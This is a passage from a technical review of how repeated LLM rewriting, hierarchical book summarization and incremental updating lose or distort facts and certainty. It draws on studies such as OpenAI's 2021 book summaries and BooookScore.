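The measures also have weaknesses. Acharjee and colleagues score hallucination by averaging, across all steps, how far each summary fails to follow from the original. A chain whose five summaries all repeat one false claim can get the same score as a chain whose five summaries each contain a new one. Their entropy measure sums −*p* log *p* over the facts, where *p* is the probability that a fact is preserved. A lower sum is supposed to be better, but a fact adds zero to the sum whether it is certain to be lost (*p* = 0) or certain to be preserved (*p* = 1).

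### Rephrasing and translating without shortening

Other experiments repeat a task that should leave the content alone. They show what rewriting does when nothing forces the model to drop anything.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, among them GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and did not check facts. To find out whether different texts drift towards the same end point, they fitted a line for each property:

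final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is 1, differences between the starting texts persist in full, and if it is 0, they disappear. For *s* between −1 and 1, the chain approaches the value *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor, with strength 1 − |*s*|. They found an attractor in every case, weakest for rephrasing, the most constrained task, and strongest for continuing the text. Its location differed between models. Under repeated processing, GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them.

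*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines how factual accuracy changes when text is translated repeatedly. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each round trip, a stronger model estimated the share of claims in the resulting text that the original passage supported. For news articles, that share fell more than four times as fast when the other language was Thai as when it was French.

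One of their Thai chains began with a text about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a car worth £50,000. In the version from the tenth round trip, a bus was fined $50,000, and in the version from the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. The number 50,000 remained through all 100 round trips, but its meaning changed twice. Key phrases similarly lasted longer than facts in the medical chains.

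In chains that mixed several languages and models, support fell to between 5% and 8% after ten rounds and to 4% after a hundred. The decline slowed only because almost no support remained. In a separate test, the models rephrased 30 English news articles without translating them. The loss was steadier in that test and had not clearly stopped after 100 steps.

### How certain a claim sounds

A text can keep all its claims and still mislead by stating them too firmly. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by having newer models paraphrase single sentences five times in a row. Another model judged whether each version sounded more or less certain than the original. Its judgments matched the average human rating more closely than a typical person's did, although people often disagree about certainty.

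Most of the change in sentences about scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but in sentences from radiology reports it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one step and 40% after five. If each step had affected a fifth of the sentences that were still unchanged, the figure after five steps would have been 67%, so the errors accumulated more slowly than a constant rate predicts. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedging expressions per word, which gave the models more to remove, but Belem and colleagues did not establish that this was why the change kept growing.

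Ghafouri and Ferrara found that tentative texts became more confident and confident texts became more tentative. They wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and passed each through 100 steps. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and converged on about 4.4. The average gap between the more confident half and the more tentative half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. In Perez and colleagues' terms, this corresponds to an *s* of roughly 0.08, a very strong attractor.

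In both findings, hedged text becomes firmer. The findings are less consistent for confident text, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini model made about 20% of the already confident scientific sentences even more confident. Ghafouri and Ferrara's most assertive versions contained the phrases "biological certainty" and "mathematical fact", and a model may tone down language like that while leaving ordinary confident statements unchanged.

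### Settings and instructions that reduce the distortion

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In a test by Mohamed and colleagues, Llama repeatedly translated news articles into French and back. At a temperature close to zero, the articles lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1 they lost accuracy throughout. A model without randomness always gives the same answer to the same input, so once a text recurs, the chain repeats forever. This cycle adds no new errors but keeps those already in the text. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly processed text can either fall into such cycles or diverge.

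When Belem and colleagues lowered the temperature to remove randomness, distortion of certainty after a single rewrite rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater confidence. The results are consistent because a model's most probable wording can be stable and still be too confident.

Stricter instructions helped in both studies. Mohamed and colleagues found that more constrained translation prompts preserved more facts over many rounds. Belem and colleagues added instructions to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the level of certainty. In single paraphrases of scientific findings, the share with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. The remaining errors raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, which would make them less likely to build up in one direction, but the researchers did not test these instructions in a chain. Using a larger model did not reliably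 help. In a single paraphrase, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 29.1% of radiology sentences, and the much larger Claude Opus 4.7 changed 27.4%.

### From a chain to a tree

The medical chains had five steps, about as many as the four rewritings in Wu and colleagues' example tree. But each step in the chains only halved the text, while the steps in the tree shortened it by factors of three to seven, so survival rates from one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

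A chain also avoids some of the errors that occur in a tree. Each summarizer in a chain sees all that remains of the text, so a name is never left in a separate chunk, and there is no joining of separate summaries, the step that produced the false claim that Tomas wrecked the boat.

On the other hand, a careless summary does more harm in a chain than in a tree, because everything in a chain passes through it. If one summary in 100 is careless, a five-step chain has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one. The example tree has about 224 summaries, so its chance is 89%, but a careless leaf summary spoils only one chunk in 200. Any single detail passes through four summaries on its way up the tree, so it has a 3.9% chance of meeting a careless one.

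The chains of 50 or 100 steps are closer in depth to a running summary, but their output can stop changing because no new text is added. In a running summary, each new chunk can still push out details.

How well an argument survives also depends on what else is in the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed arguments about a housing dispute through chains, first one at a time and then together. A weak environmental argument for building had a fidelity score of 0.34 on its own and 0.14 when the text also contained the other arguments. In a tree, every merge adds competing content from other chunks.

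## OpenAI's summaries of whole books, 2021

Unlike a chain, a summary tree includes a step that joins the summaries of different pieces. Wu and colleagues had their models do this about two dozen times per book. The models date from 2021 and are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date. But several of their errors probably arose because the input to a step lacked a necessary page, and a better model given the same input would have lacked that page too.

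### Training one step at a time

The researchers started with two versions of GPT-3, which had 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. People first wrote summaries for the models to imitate, then compared pairs of model-written summaries of the same input. The researchers used these comparisons to train a separate reward model to predict which summary a person would prefer. Finally, the summarizing model wrote more summaries, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust it towards ones that the reward model scored highly. Including reading time, a person needed about 1.8 minutes to compare two summaries of a chunk of a book and about 6.5 minutes to write one.

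Each of these examples covered one step of a tree. A person saw the input to that step, either a chunk of the book or a row of summaries, and wrote or judged a summary of it. A single model learned the steps at all heights, but the reward for one step never counted towards another. If a leaf summary leaves out the tea tin, and the summary from a much later merge doesn't explain why the insurer cleared Tomas as a result, the later summary may get a low score while the leaf summary keeps its high one. The training therefore did not directly reward the model for keeping details that later steps would need.

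The researchers first trained only on the opening 10 to 13 chunks of each book. They then added the merge that joins those chunks, and later trained on whole trees. They call the opening chunks and their merge the first subtree, which covers only about 5% to 6.5% of an average book.

### What a summarizer knows of the story so far

Each input also included earlier summaries from the same level, and the new summary was supposed to continue smoothly from them. This should fix the simplest problems caused by splitting the text, such as a "she" without a name, but there is little evidence of the benefit. Wu and colleagues found early on that including earlier summaries made a model better at predicting what people had written, but they don't report a comparison of human ratings with and without them.

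When space ran out, the program discarded the oldest summaries first. A leaf step has room for about ten, so a leaf step in chapter 20 has no access to chapter 1, even if the summary of chapter 1 mentions the tin. Merging steps have room for fewer. A merge of ten full-length leaf summaries has space for three earlier summaries of 192 tokens, and a merge of thirteen has space for one. Each earlier summary covers at least 6,000 tokens of the book, but in much less detail.

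Earlier summaries also contain no information about later events. When the model summarizes the first chapter, nothing in its input shows that an insurer will later accuse Tomas.

Earlier summaries can even spread mistakes. If one leaf summary wrongly puts Ruth in the boat, the next leaf step receives that as part of the story so far. An error can therefore pass between summaries on the same level as well as up the tree, which the simple calculation with four rewritings does not include. It is unknown how often this happened.

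### Ratings from people who had read the books

In the main test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book-rating website Goodreads, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Each model wrote three summaries of each book, 120 in total. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The raters agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

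Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and over 15% scored 5. But 5% of 120 is only six summaries, which could come from as few as two books. On average, the models did significantly worse than people. They did best on nonfiction, perhaps because it more often states its main points outright. All six nonfiction books were among the eleven with the highest average ratings.

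The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings for any individual step. Wu and colleagues consider this unsurprising because the final summary reflects errors from every level below it. They are probably right, but the two kinds of ratings were made differently. Ratings of single steps ignore errors inherited from the input, while people who rated a whole-book summary had read the book and could notice those errors. Compounding errors would lower the whole-book ratings, but the ratings would also be lower if raters were stricter about whole books, or if reducing a book to a paragraph were harder than any single step.

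Strictness is a less likely explanation because the researchers told raters to judge each summary relative to its length, so a short summary should not have lost points for being short. The same raters also gave human-written summaries of the same books about 6 on average, so a whole-book summary could score well. Measuring compounding directly would require rating the summaries at every height against the book itself, which the researchers did not do.

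### Moving the cuts

Wu and colleagues got three different summaries of a book from a model at temperature 0 by changing the random number that determined where the program cut the text. They found that moving the cuts changes the summaries significantly. They don't say how they judged this, so "significantly" is a description and not the result of a statistical test.

Moving the cuts could have a large effect because space in a summary is limited, so whether a detail is included depends on what else is in its chunk. Ines's hiding place may be worth mentioning if little else happens in the chunk, but not if the chunk also contains the storm. A different leaf summary then changes the input to later leaf steps, which receive it as an earlier summary, and to the merge above.

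Two different summaries can both be good, so the variation doesn't prove that any of them contained errors. But whether the reader learns about the tin can depend on a random number. Someone could cut a book in several ways and compare the resulting summaries. A claim that appears in only one of them is worth checking, although they may all share mistakes that the model tends to make.

### Answering questions from the summaries

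The researchers also tested how much information the summaries retained, using NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. The question writers had worked from Wikipedia plot summaries. A separate model with 3 billion parameters, UnifiedQA, tried to answer each question using only the final summary or all the summaries one level below it, joined together.

ROUGE-L, one of the scores for these answers, measures the overlap between an answer and a reference answer. It uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has *L* words and the two answers have *m* and *n* words, the usual version with equal weights is

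ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

and researchers often multiply it by 100. Suppose the question is where Ines hid the key and the reference answer is "in a tea tin". The answer "she hid it in the tin" shares the sequence "in … tin" and scores 2 × 2 / (6 + 4), or 40. The wrong answer "in a coffee tin" shares "in a … tin" and scores 75. So a single score means little, and even an average over many questions is only a rough measure of how many answers were right.

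| Summarizing model or other system | Text used for answering | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion parameters, trained on whole trees | Summaries one level below the top | 21.03 |
| 175 billion parameters, trained on whole trees | Final summary | 18.47 |
| 175 billion parameters, trained on first subtrees | Summaries one level below the top | 21.55 |
| 6 billion parameters, trained on whole trees | Summaries one level below the top | 17.01 |
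| Search system by Izacard and Grave (2020) | Passages found in the full text | 32.0 |

The last merge lowered the score by 2.56 points, or 12%. The other three measures that Wu and colleagues used also fell. The true loss is larger than 12%, because the model answering the questions scores some points even without a summary.

However, the final summary is also much shorter. On a different set of books, the joined summaries one level below the top averaged 719 tokens, while a final summary could have at most 384. This difference in length alone could explain the whole drop. As with the medical chains, testing this would require a comparison with a summary of the same length written directly from the book.

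Model size mattered more than the last merge, since answers based on the large model's final summary were better than those based on the small model's longer summaries from before that merge. Izacard and Grave's system, which searches the full text for relevant passages, did much better than either. Part of its lead may come from its answering model, because OpenAI's researchers found that answers from summaries depended heavily on which model produced them. OpenAI amended its original claim about NarrativeQA after learning of earlier work with better results.

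A correct answer may also come from a detail that was missing from the tree of summaries but that the model had learned in training. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters answered these questions extremely well without any summary, evidently because it had learned about the books in training. The researchers therefore used UnifiedQA, which did not have this advantage, to answer the questions, but GPT-3 still wrote the summaries. In one check, they renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, including the villain Voldemort, and the summarizing model still rendered "you-know-who" as Voldemort.

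Such memories can also introduce errors. A summary of a prequel to *The Hunger Games* mentioned characters from the original trilogy who don't appear in the prequel.

### Errors checked against the books

Wu and colleagues blame a lack of context for the false marriage proposal in the summary of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, where the man only wanted a dance. They don't say which passage the model misread, but one at the Lucas family's party would fit. Darcy "requested to be allowed the honour of her hand" just after Sir William Lucas has urged Elizabeth to dance, and Sir William praises her dancing soon afterwards. A chunk of 600 tokens would almost certainly include one of these remarks. If this was the passage, the model had the clue in its input and still gave the phrase its more familiar meaning, so splitting the book into chunks can't be the whole explanation. If it was another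 passage, the clue may have been further away.

A misreading like this may also last longer than the correct detail would have. The next merge would probably leave out a refused dance but keep a refused proposal, because a proposal is a major event. Elizabeth does refuse a proposal from Darcy later in the novel, so a merge further up could include two proposals or place the real one much too early.

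Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom* is about Gifty, a neuroscientist whose brother died of an overdose. In a summary by the large model, her brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose three months after their parents come to America. In the next paragraph, someone called Nana, whom the summary never introduces, injures himself playing basketball, becomes addicted to a painkiller and also dies of a heroin overdose. A reader would think that two people had died.

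In the novel, Buzz and Nana are the same person. Buzz is the code name Gifty gives Nana in her childhood journal, according to the study guide LitCharts' *Transcendent Kingdom*. Gyasi discusses the code names with Monaco (2020) in *Yaa Gyasi on Her Stunning New Novel*. The timing is also wrong. According to LitCharts, Nana was born in Ghana before the move and died as a teenager, after years of looking after his younger sister in America.

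Most likely, some leaf summaries called him Buzz and others called him Nana, and none that reached the same merge included the fact that both names refer to one person. The code name appears as early as chapter 4, and according to LitCharts, the journal still uses it in chapter 37, in an entry from the night before Nana dies. By then the summaries of the early chapters would have dropped out of the input. The "three months" is a hallucinated link in time, whereas the second brother appeared because the summary lost a link that the book does contain. The raters gave this summary 4 for accuracy and 3 overall.

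Raters also reported a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency, though the best-rated summary from the large model opens with his victory in 2008. A likely cause of the omission is that much of the memoir takes the presidency for granted. In a chunk about an oil spill or a military raid, the office is background, and the leaf summary has only 128 tokens to describe the event. If many leaf summaries omit the presidency, the most important fact about the book may appear in very few of the summaries the model merges.

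Other summaries used their space badly. The best one from a version of the large model trained only by imitation does mention that Obama was president, but it uses two of its eight sentences to introduce a woman named Laura and describe her cancer.

The raters also noticed that the model tended to focus on earlier material. In the constant-rate calculation, details from every chunk had the same chance of reaching the top of a tree, so this tendency must have another cause. The model may, for example, have favoured the beginning of each input, but the researchers don't offer an explanation.

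### Late revelations and faint themes

Wu and colleagues worried that dividing a book in advance may make it hard to handle details that become important only later and themes spread thinly over many chapters.

A late revelation caused a problem even in one of the model's best summaries, which scored 5 overall. In the novel *Big Summer*, Daphne, who promotes products online, investigates the murder of her friend Drue. The killer is Leela Thakoon, whose clothing line Daphne agrees to promote at the start. A human-written summary names Leela in its first sentence. The model's summary opens with Daphne's job at "Leef Fashion" and doesn't mention Leela until she becomes the suspect, so a reader can't tell that the killer is the woman who hired Daphne. Mentioning only "Leef Fashion" was probably reasonable in a summary of the first chapter, which comes before the murder.

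Sometimes a later chapter corrects an earlier one. In the researchers' bonus summary of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, Harry's parents died in a car crash. In the novel, this is a lie his aunt and uncle tell him, and a few chapters later he learns that Voldemort murdered them. A leaf summary that mentions the crash may be faithful to its chunk. The final summary is wrong because no later step replaced the claim, even though the story was very probably in the model's training data.

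Repeated summarizing can lose a theme that is spread thinly through a book. Suppose each of a book's 200 chunks contains one small hint that a character is growing resentful, each leaf summary keeps its hint with probability 0.05, and the model needs at least three hints in one input to notice the pattern. Someone who reads the whole book comes across all 200 hints, but only about ten survive in the leaf summaries. The program divides these summaries among 20 merges of ten. Each merge has only about a 1% chance of receiving three or more hints, so the chance that at least one merge does is about 21%. A merge that receives a single hint will probably drop it as trivial.

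The researchers suggest that a model could learn how to divide the task instead of following a fixed rule. In their general scheme, a model can set one subtask at a time and choose the next based on the answers so far. After processing the revelation that a tea tin cleared Tomas, it could go back to the early chapters and look for mentions of a tin. This would help with late revelations but less with the resentment, because if every hint of it has gone, the model has no cue to look for it. The researchers doubt that a learned division would solve everything, and they leave open which tasks people can usefully break into parts.

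### Why the higher levels were hard to train

To train a model to merge summaries, the researchers needed a supply of them. Having people write them all would have cost far too much, so the researchers used their best existing model to write the lower-level summaries. People then wrote or compared merged versions of these, and the model learned from their writing and comparisons. But training also changed the model, so its new summaries of the book's passages differed from the ones it had learned to merge.

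Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that a model's outputs change the kind of input it receives. As a possible cause, they mention that reinforcement learning at some point led the model to favour summaries that began with a character's name and the word "reflects". A merging step trained on ordinary summaries might then receive ten or more with the same opening.

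At the leaves of the tree, most of the input is the book itself, which doesn't change. The mismatch is greater later in the book, where the input includes more earlier summaries, and greatest near the top of the tree, where the model wrote all of the input. The researchers did not measure the mismatch systematically.

A shift can also be an improvement, since better leaf summaries also differ from the old ones. Additional rounds of training on leaf summaries generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1, as one would expect if errors at the bottom cause errors further up. However, the same model wrote both kinds of summary, so it may also have become better at merging.

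People's judgments also became less reliable towards the top. The quality of the input summaries fell from level to level, and raters agreed less often when they found the input less coherent. For example, if the input contains the claims that Tomas wrecked the boat and that a tin cleared him, one rater may prefer a summary that keeps the contradiction, while another may prefer one that smooths it over, and neither can look up what happened. The reward model is then trained on inconsistent preferences at the levels where the most errors have built up.

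This may be part of why training on whole trees didn't help. Models trained only on first subtrees, which cover just the opening pages of a book and one merge, did about as well on whole books as models trained on whole trees. On NarrativeQA, the large first-subtree model did slightly better. Merging summaries from late in a book is evidently similar enough to merging those from its opening that the skill carries over.

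The choice of training examples may have contributed. Only about a third of the practice tasks in whole-tree training were leaf steps, while 200 of the 224 summaries in the example tree are leaf summaries. The best large model from this training was worse than its first-subtree counterpart at the lower levels and better at the higher ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the whole-book ratings. The researchers also did little to tune the training settings for the large models, because each attempt was expensive.

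After training on more whole-tree data, the final large model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and its ratings fell at every height. The researchers first suspected the reward model or the imitation-trained model that practice started from, but neither had become significantly worse at the lower levels. They write that they have no good hypothesis and can't rule out a programming error or bad luck in one training run. The decline is therefore poor evidence about summary trees in general.

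### Letting judges consult the book

As a remedy for errors that pass from one level to the next, Wu and colleagues would have liked to define each task as summarizing the part of the book that a step covers, with the lower summaries only as an aid. Judges could then check the original text whenever the input was contradictory or confusing, perhaps with the help of a model that answers questions about it. A judge who checked the pages about the storm would reject "Tomas wrecks the boat", even if a merge had copied the claim faithfully from a lower summary. At the top of the tree, the reward would depend on how well the summary fits the book and not just the summaries beneath it.

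OpenAI's researchers chose the simpler version because their models' context windows were too short for the alternative, which would also have complicated their software and made the raters' work harder.

It would also have worked better for false claims than for omissions. A person who can see the whole tree can often trace a suspicious claim to the page it came from, which the researchers count as an advantage of summarizing in steps. But an omission leaves no claim to trace, so a judge would have to read the chapter to discover that a summary lacks the tea tin. The researchers had cut up the books partly to save people that reading.

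## Hierarchical merging compared with incremental updating

Wu and colleagues tested only summary trees. Two years later, Chang and colleagues compared trees with running summaries, using models that they prompted without further training. They had worried that merging would work poorly on novels that jump between periods or points of view, but merging produced the more coherent summaries in nearly all their tests.

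### What confused the readers

The researchers collected 100 books from the previous year, mostly fiction, averaging 190,000 tokens. Older books would have been a poor test because GPT-4 could complete some published summaries of classics when given the summaries' opening words. The researchers found no summaries of the new books online.

GPT-4 summarized every book by both hierarchical merging and incremental updating, using chunks of 4,096 tokens and a summary limit of 1,200 tokens. Four experienced proofreaders each read the summaries of 25 books, but not the books themselves. They highlighted whatever confused them and wrote down the questions it raised. They marked 1,193 errors, 840 in the incrementally updated summaries and 353 in the merged ones.

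These totals overstate the difference, because the running summaries were longer. The error rates imply about 38 sentences per running summary and 28 per merged one. Running summaries had 2.4 times as many errors in total, but about 1.7 times as many per sentence. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences, and its last row is the sum of the others.

| Type of error | What the reader meets | Updating | Merging |
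|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object without key details | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | An event without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | An action without a clear reason | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | A sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail that adds nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
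| Inconsistency | Two claims that contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | Bad grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| All types | | 21.86 | 12.70 |

The three kinds of omission make up 65% of the errors in running summaries and 57% in merged ones. This is unsurprising when a model reduces 190,000 tokens to about a thousand. It can mention a character in three words, but it needs a clause to explain who she is, and the summary doesn't have room to explain every character.

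Incremental updating is more likely to leave a character unintroduced, because the introduction and the later mention enter the summary at different times. Suppose a running summary of the boat story introduces "Ruth, the harbour master" early on. Thirty chunks later the summary is too long, and the `compress` step cuts the introduction but keeps a sentence about Ruth's log. A merging step writes a new text from the input summaries, so it can introduce Ruth at her first mention if any of them includes who she is.

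GPT-4's running summary of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning* mistakenly mentions Latika before identifying her. A dying man shares his memories with her, but the reader only learns in the next paragraph that she is the oldest granddaughter. The merged summary of the same novel leaves two characters unnamed near the end, an older woman and a young man who stand by a lake and talk about their shared history. In Chang and colleagues' version of merging, the model sees no earlier summaries when it summarizes a chunk, so if the last chapter doesn't name the pair, the summary of its chunk can't either.

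Merging had lower rates of every error type except inconsistency. The inconsistency rates were 0.97 for running summaries and 1.03 for merged ones, which correspond to roughly 37 and 29 cases, so the difference is far too small to show that merging is worse. Still, something seems to cancel merging's advantage here. One plausible reason is that separate leaf summaries can contradict each other about who someone is, and the merging step doesn't have the source text to resolve the contradiction. In an update, the model's input includes both the old claim and the new chunk, so it has a chance to detect the conflict.

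Other annotators later checked the highlights and agreed at least partly with 79.7% of them. Nobody measured how many errors the proofreaders missed.

### A score for coherence

Paying people to read every summary was too expensive for a larger comparison, so Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight types of error. It received the whole summary and one sentence at a time, along with definitions of the errors and 42 annotated example sentences. The resulting score, BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences in which it found no error:

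BooookScore = 100 × (sentences without an error) / (all sentences)

If GPT-4 finds errors in 7 of 40 sentences, the summary scores 82.5. A sentence with three errors counts the same as a sentence with one, and every type of error has the same weight.

GPT-4's judgments were about as reliable as the proofreaders', with annotators accepting 78.2% of them. Scores based on the proofreaders' highlights were 82.1 for updating and 89.4 for merging, and GPT-4's were 82.4 and 90.8. However, GPT-4 reported more omissions and fewer duplications than people did.

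The next table compares five models. Chunks were 2,048 tokens long unless the table gives another size, and the final summary could be at most 900 tokens.

| Model | Merging | Updating | Merging's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 82.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 2 | 91.1 | 78.6 | 12.5 |
| Claude 2, chunks of 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 | −0.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84.2 | 67.0 | 17.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5 | 64.5 | 17.0 |
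| LLaMA 2 7B | 72.4 | failed | |

The researchers think updating did worse than merging because its instructions are harder to follow. The results fit this explanation fairly well. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral scored about 17 points lower with updating, and LLaMA 2, the weakest model, couldn't do it at all. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, then failed to compress it as instructed. Claude 2 was the best at merging, but its score fell nearly twice as much as GPT-4's with updating, so a model that merges well doesn't necessarily update well.

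These models are all from 2023, and current ones follow complicated instructions much better, so the size of the gap is out of date. But a running summary still has to fit an entire book into the same small space.

### Why larger chunks helped only one procedure

Increasing the chunk size to 88,000 tokens raised Claude 2's score for updating by 12.3 points and lowered its score for merging by 0.8, which left the two procedures 0.6 points apart. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because when Chang and colleagues repeatedly resampled one set of 100 scores, the average varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

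"BooookScore" concludes that Claude 2 benefits from fewer updates and compressions. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, an average book has 93 chunks and needs 92 updates, while with chunks of 88,000 tokens it has three chunks and needs two. But larger chunks also let the model see more of the story at once. A chunk that covers a third of a novel will often contain both a character's introduction and the scene where she matters.

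The merging scores support the researchers' explanation. If seeing more of the story at once were enough, the leaf summaries should also have become more coherent and merging should have improved too, but it didn't. The number of rewritings probably stayed the same under merging. Claude 2 could read at least 88,000 tokens, and 93 leaf summaries of 900 tokens each would total about 84,000. If none was longer than that, one merge could take them all, and every detail would be rewritten twice with either chunk size.

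GPT-4's scores give less support to the idea that fewer updates improve coherence. Its running summaries scored 82.4 with chunks of 4,096 tokens and 82.5 with chunks of 2,048, although the larger chunks halved the number of updates. The limit on summary length also changed, from 1,200 tokens to 900, which could have affected the scores. But among the 100 running summaries made with the smaller chunks, longer ones were no more or less coherent than shorter ones, so the limit is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from fewer updates.

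Perhaps coherence depends on how long the summary stays full, since the model must then remove something to make each addition. With 46 or 92 updates, the summary is full for nearly the whole book, while with two updates the model hardly has to remove anything. If so, only very large chunks would improve coherence much.

Larger chunks also led to omissions that were not reflected in the score. With 88,000-token chunks, Claude 2's summaries of *A History of Burning* left out the whole story of the family's first generation and concentrated on the end of the book. Chang and colleagues link this to the known tendency of models to neglect parts of a long input. Someone who hadn't read the novel would not notice the omission, because nothing in the summary refers to the first generation.

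### Detail against structure

The same four annotators also compared the two GPT-4 summaries of each book without knowing which procedure had produced each one. Each row of the table adds up to 100 books.

| Which summary is better? | Updating | Merging | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic and clarity | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

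Annotators clearly preferred the updated summaries for their detail. Overall, they preferred the merged summaries by 54 to 44, but this is weak evidence because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three if they had no preference. Some annotators chose the updated summary overall because they cared more about its detail than about its rough structure. Annotators' preferences for individual summaries did not correlate with BooookScore.

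Chang and colleagues found that people preferred incremental summaries only for their detail, but researchers sometimes cite these results as evidence that updating is better overall. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories* (2025), a study of how to judge long fiction automatically, uses incremental summaries and cites Chang and colleagues for the claim that they align better with human preferences.

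Incremental updating may also have done worse on coherence partly because its summaries were more detailed. A summary that names more people has more people to introduce, and so more chances to confuse the reader. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both tended to write sentences about things like the characters' resilience and determination across generations, which make no specific claim that could confuse anyone. Such sentences count as error-free, so a model can raise its BooookScore by being vague.

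Because neither the annotators nor GPT-4 had the books when judging the summaries, the study measures coherence, not faithfulness or coverage. It counts an omission only when the gap is visible in the summary itself. A merged summary that never mentions the tea tin therefore avoids the error a running summary makes by mentioning it without explanation, even though the merged summary tells the reader less about the book. Annotators preferred the detail in running summaries, but they couldn't tell whether the details were correct or important, so their preference doesn't show which kind of summary covers the books better.

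The researchers checked faithfulness informally and found mistakes with every setup. Claude 2 consistently named the wrong mother for Hari, a character in *A History of Burning*, while GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another. A reader could notice GPT-4's contradiction but not Claude 2's mistake, so Claude 2's summary would score higher on this point even though GPT-4's was partly correct.

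### Comparisons that use the book's content

Later studies partly fill this gap by comparing the output with the text or with an expert's account of it. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, had nine models write a profile of the main character in each of 126 recent novels. The models read the novels in chunks of 3,000 tokens and used both procedures. Each profile covered the character's attributes, relationships, personality and life events. Llama 3 70B scored each part from 1 to 5 for agreement with a profile drawn from literary experts' analyses.

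Merging had the higher average for seven of the nine models. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model, averaged 3.72 with merging and 3.60 with updating. Merging had its biggest advantage in personality (4.23 to 3.87), but updating did better on events (3.58 to 3.36). Yuan and colleagues suggest that updating lets a model correct its understanding as the story goes on. This would explain the difference, since a later chapter may change what an earlier event meant, while a character's temperament shows in many chapters, so separate leaf summaries can each contain evidence of it. However, updating did better on events for only four of the nine models.

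The researchers also gave the profiles to another version of GPT-4-Turbo and asked it 445 multiple-choice questions about why characters made certain decisions. It answered 40.9% correctly without a profile and 63.1% with the experts' profile. With GPT-4-Turbo's own profiles, it answered 57.8% correctly when they were made by updating and 53.7% when they were made by merging, a difference of 18 questions. In a separate test, removing the section on events from the updated profiles lowered the score by 9.2 points, far more than removing any other section. Of the nine models that wrote profiles, four did better with updating, four did better with merging, and one did equally well with both.

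Nearly all of GPT-4-Turbo's advantage from updating came from the shorter novels. In the 47 with fewer than 120,000 tokens, it answered 61.1% of the questions correctly with updating and 51.9% with merging. These percentages fit a set of 162 questions, which would mean 15 more correct answers with updating. If the researchers used the same profiles in both tests, updating gained only about three more on the other 283 questions. A running summary that deteriorates with each update would produce this pattern. The scores for events don't show it, since updating's lead was about as large in the shorter novels as in the full set.

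*BookAsSumQA* tests whether summaries can answer questions about a book. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B summarized 30 books from 14 angles, such as romance or crime, in up to 300 tokens. A program built a network of the relationships between characters, events and ideas in each book, and GPT-4o-mini turned the most important ones into questions. Merging scored slightly higher than updating on all three measures with both models. For example, the word overlap between GPT-4o-mini's answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-1) was 22.49 with merging and 21.90 with updating.

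The books came in three lengths, so they also test whether more updates do more damage. A book of 20,000 words needs about 13 chunks of 2,048 tokens, while one of 200,000 words needs about 130. Merging's lead in ROUGE-1 was 0.85 for books under 20,000 words, 0.27 for medium ones and 0.62 for books over 200,000 words. If every update made the summary worse, the lead should have grown with length, but it did not. The measure may be too crude to show such an effect, as even the shortest books scored only about 25 and each group had only 9 to 12 books. The books were also old enough to be out of copyright, so the models may have answered some questions from memory.

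### Which parts of the text a running summary keeps

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, measured faithfulness directly. GPT-4o summarized sets of five or ten documents, including news stories and sections of scientific papers. For each sentence in a summary, a smaller model checked which document supported it best and how well. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating both gave less faithful summaries than giving GPT-4o all the documents at once.

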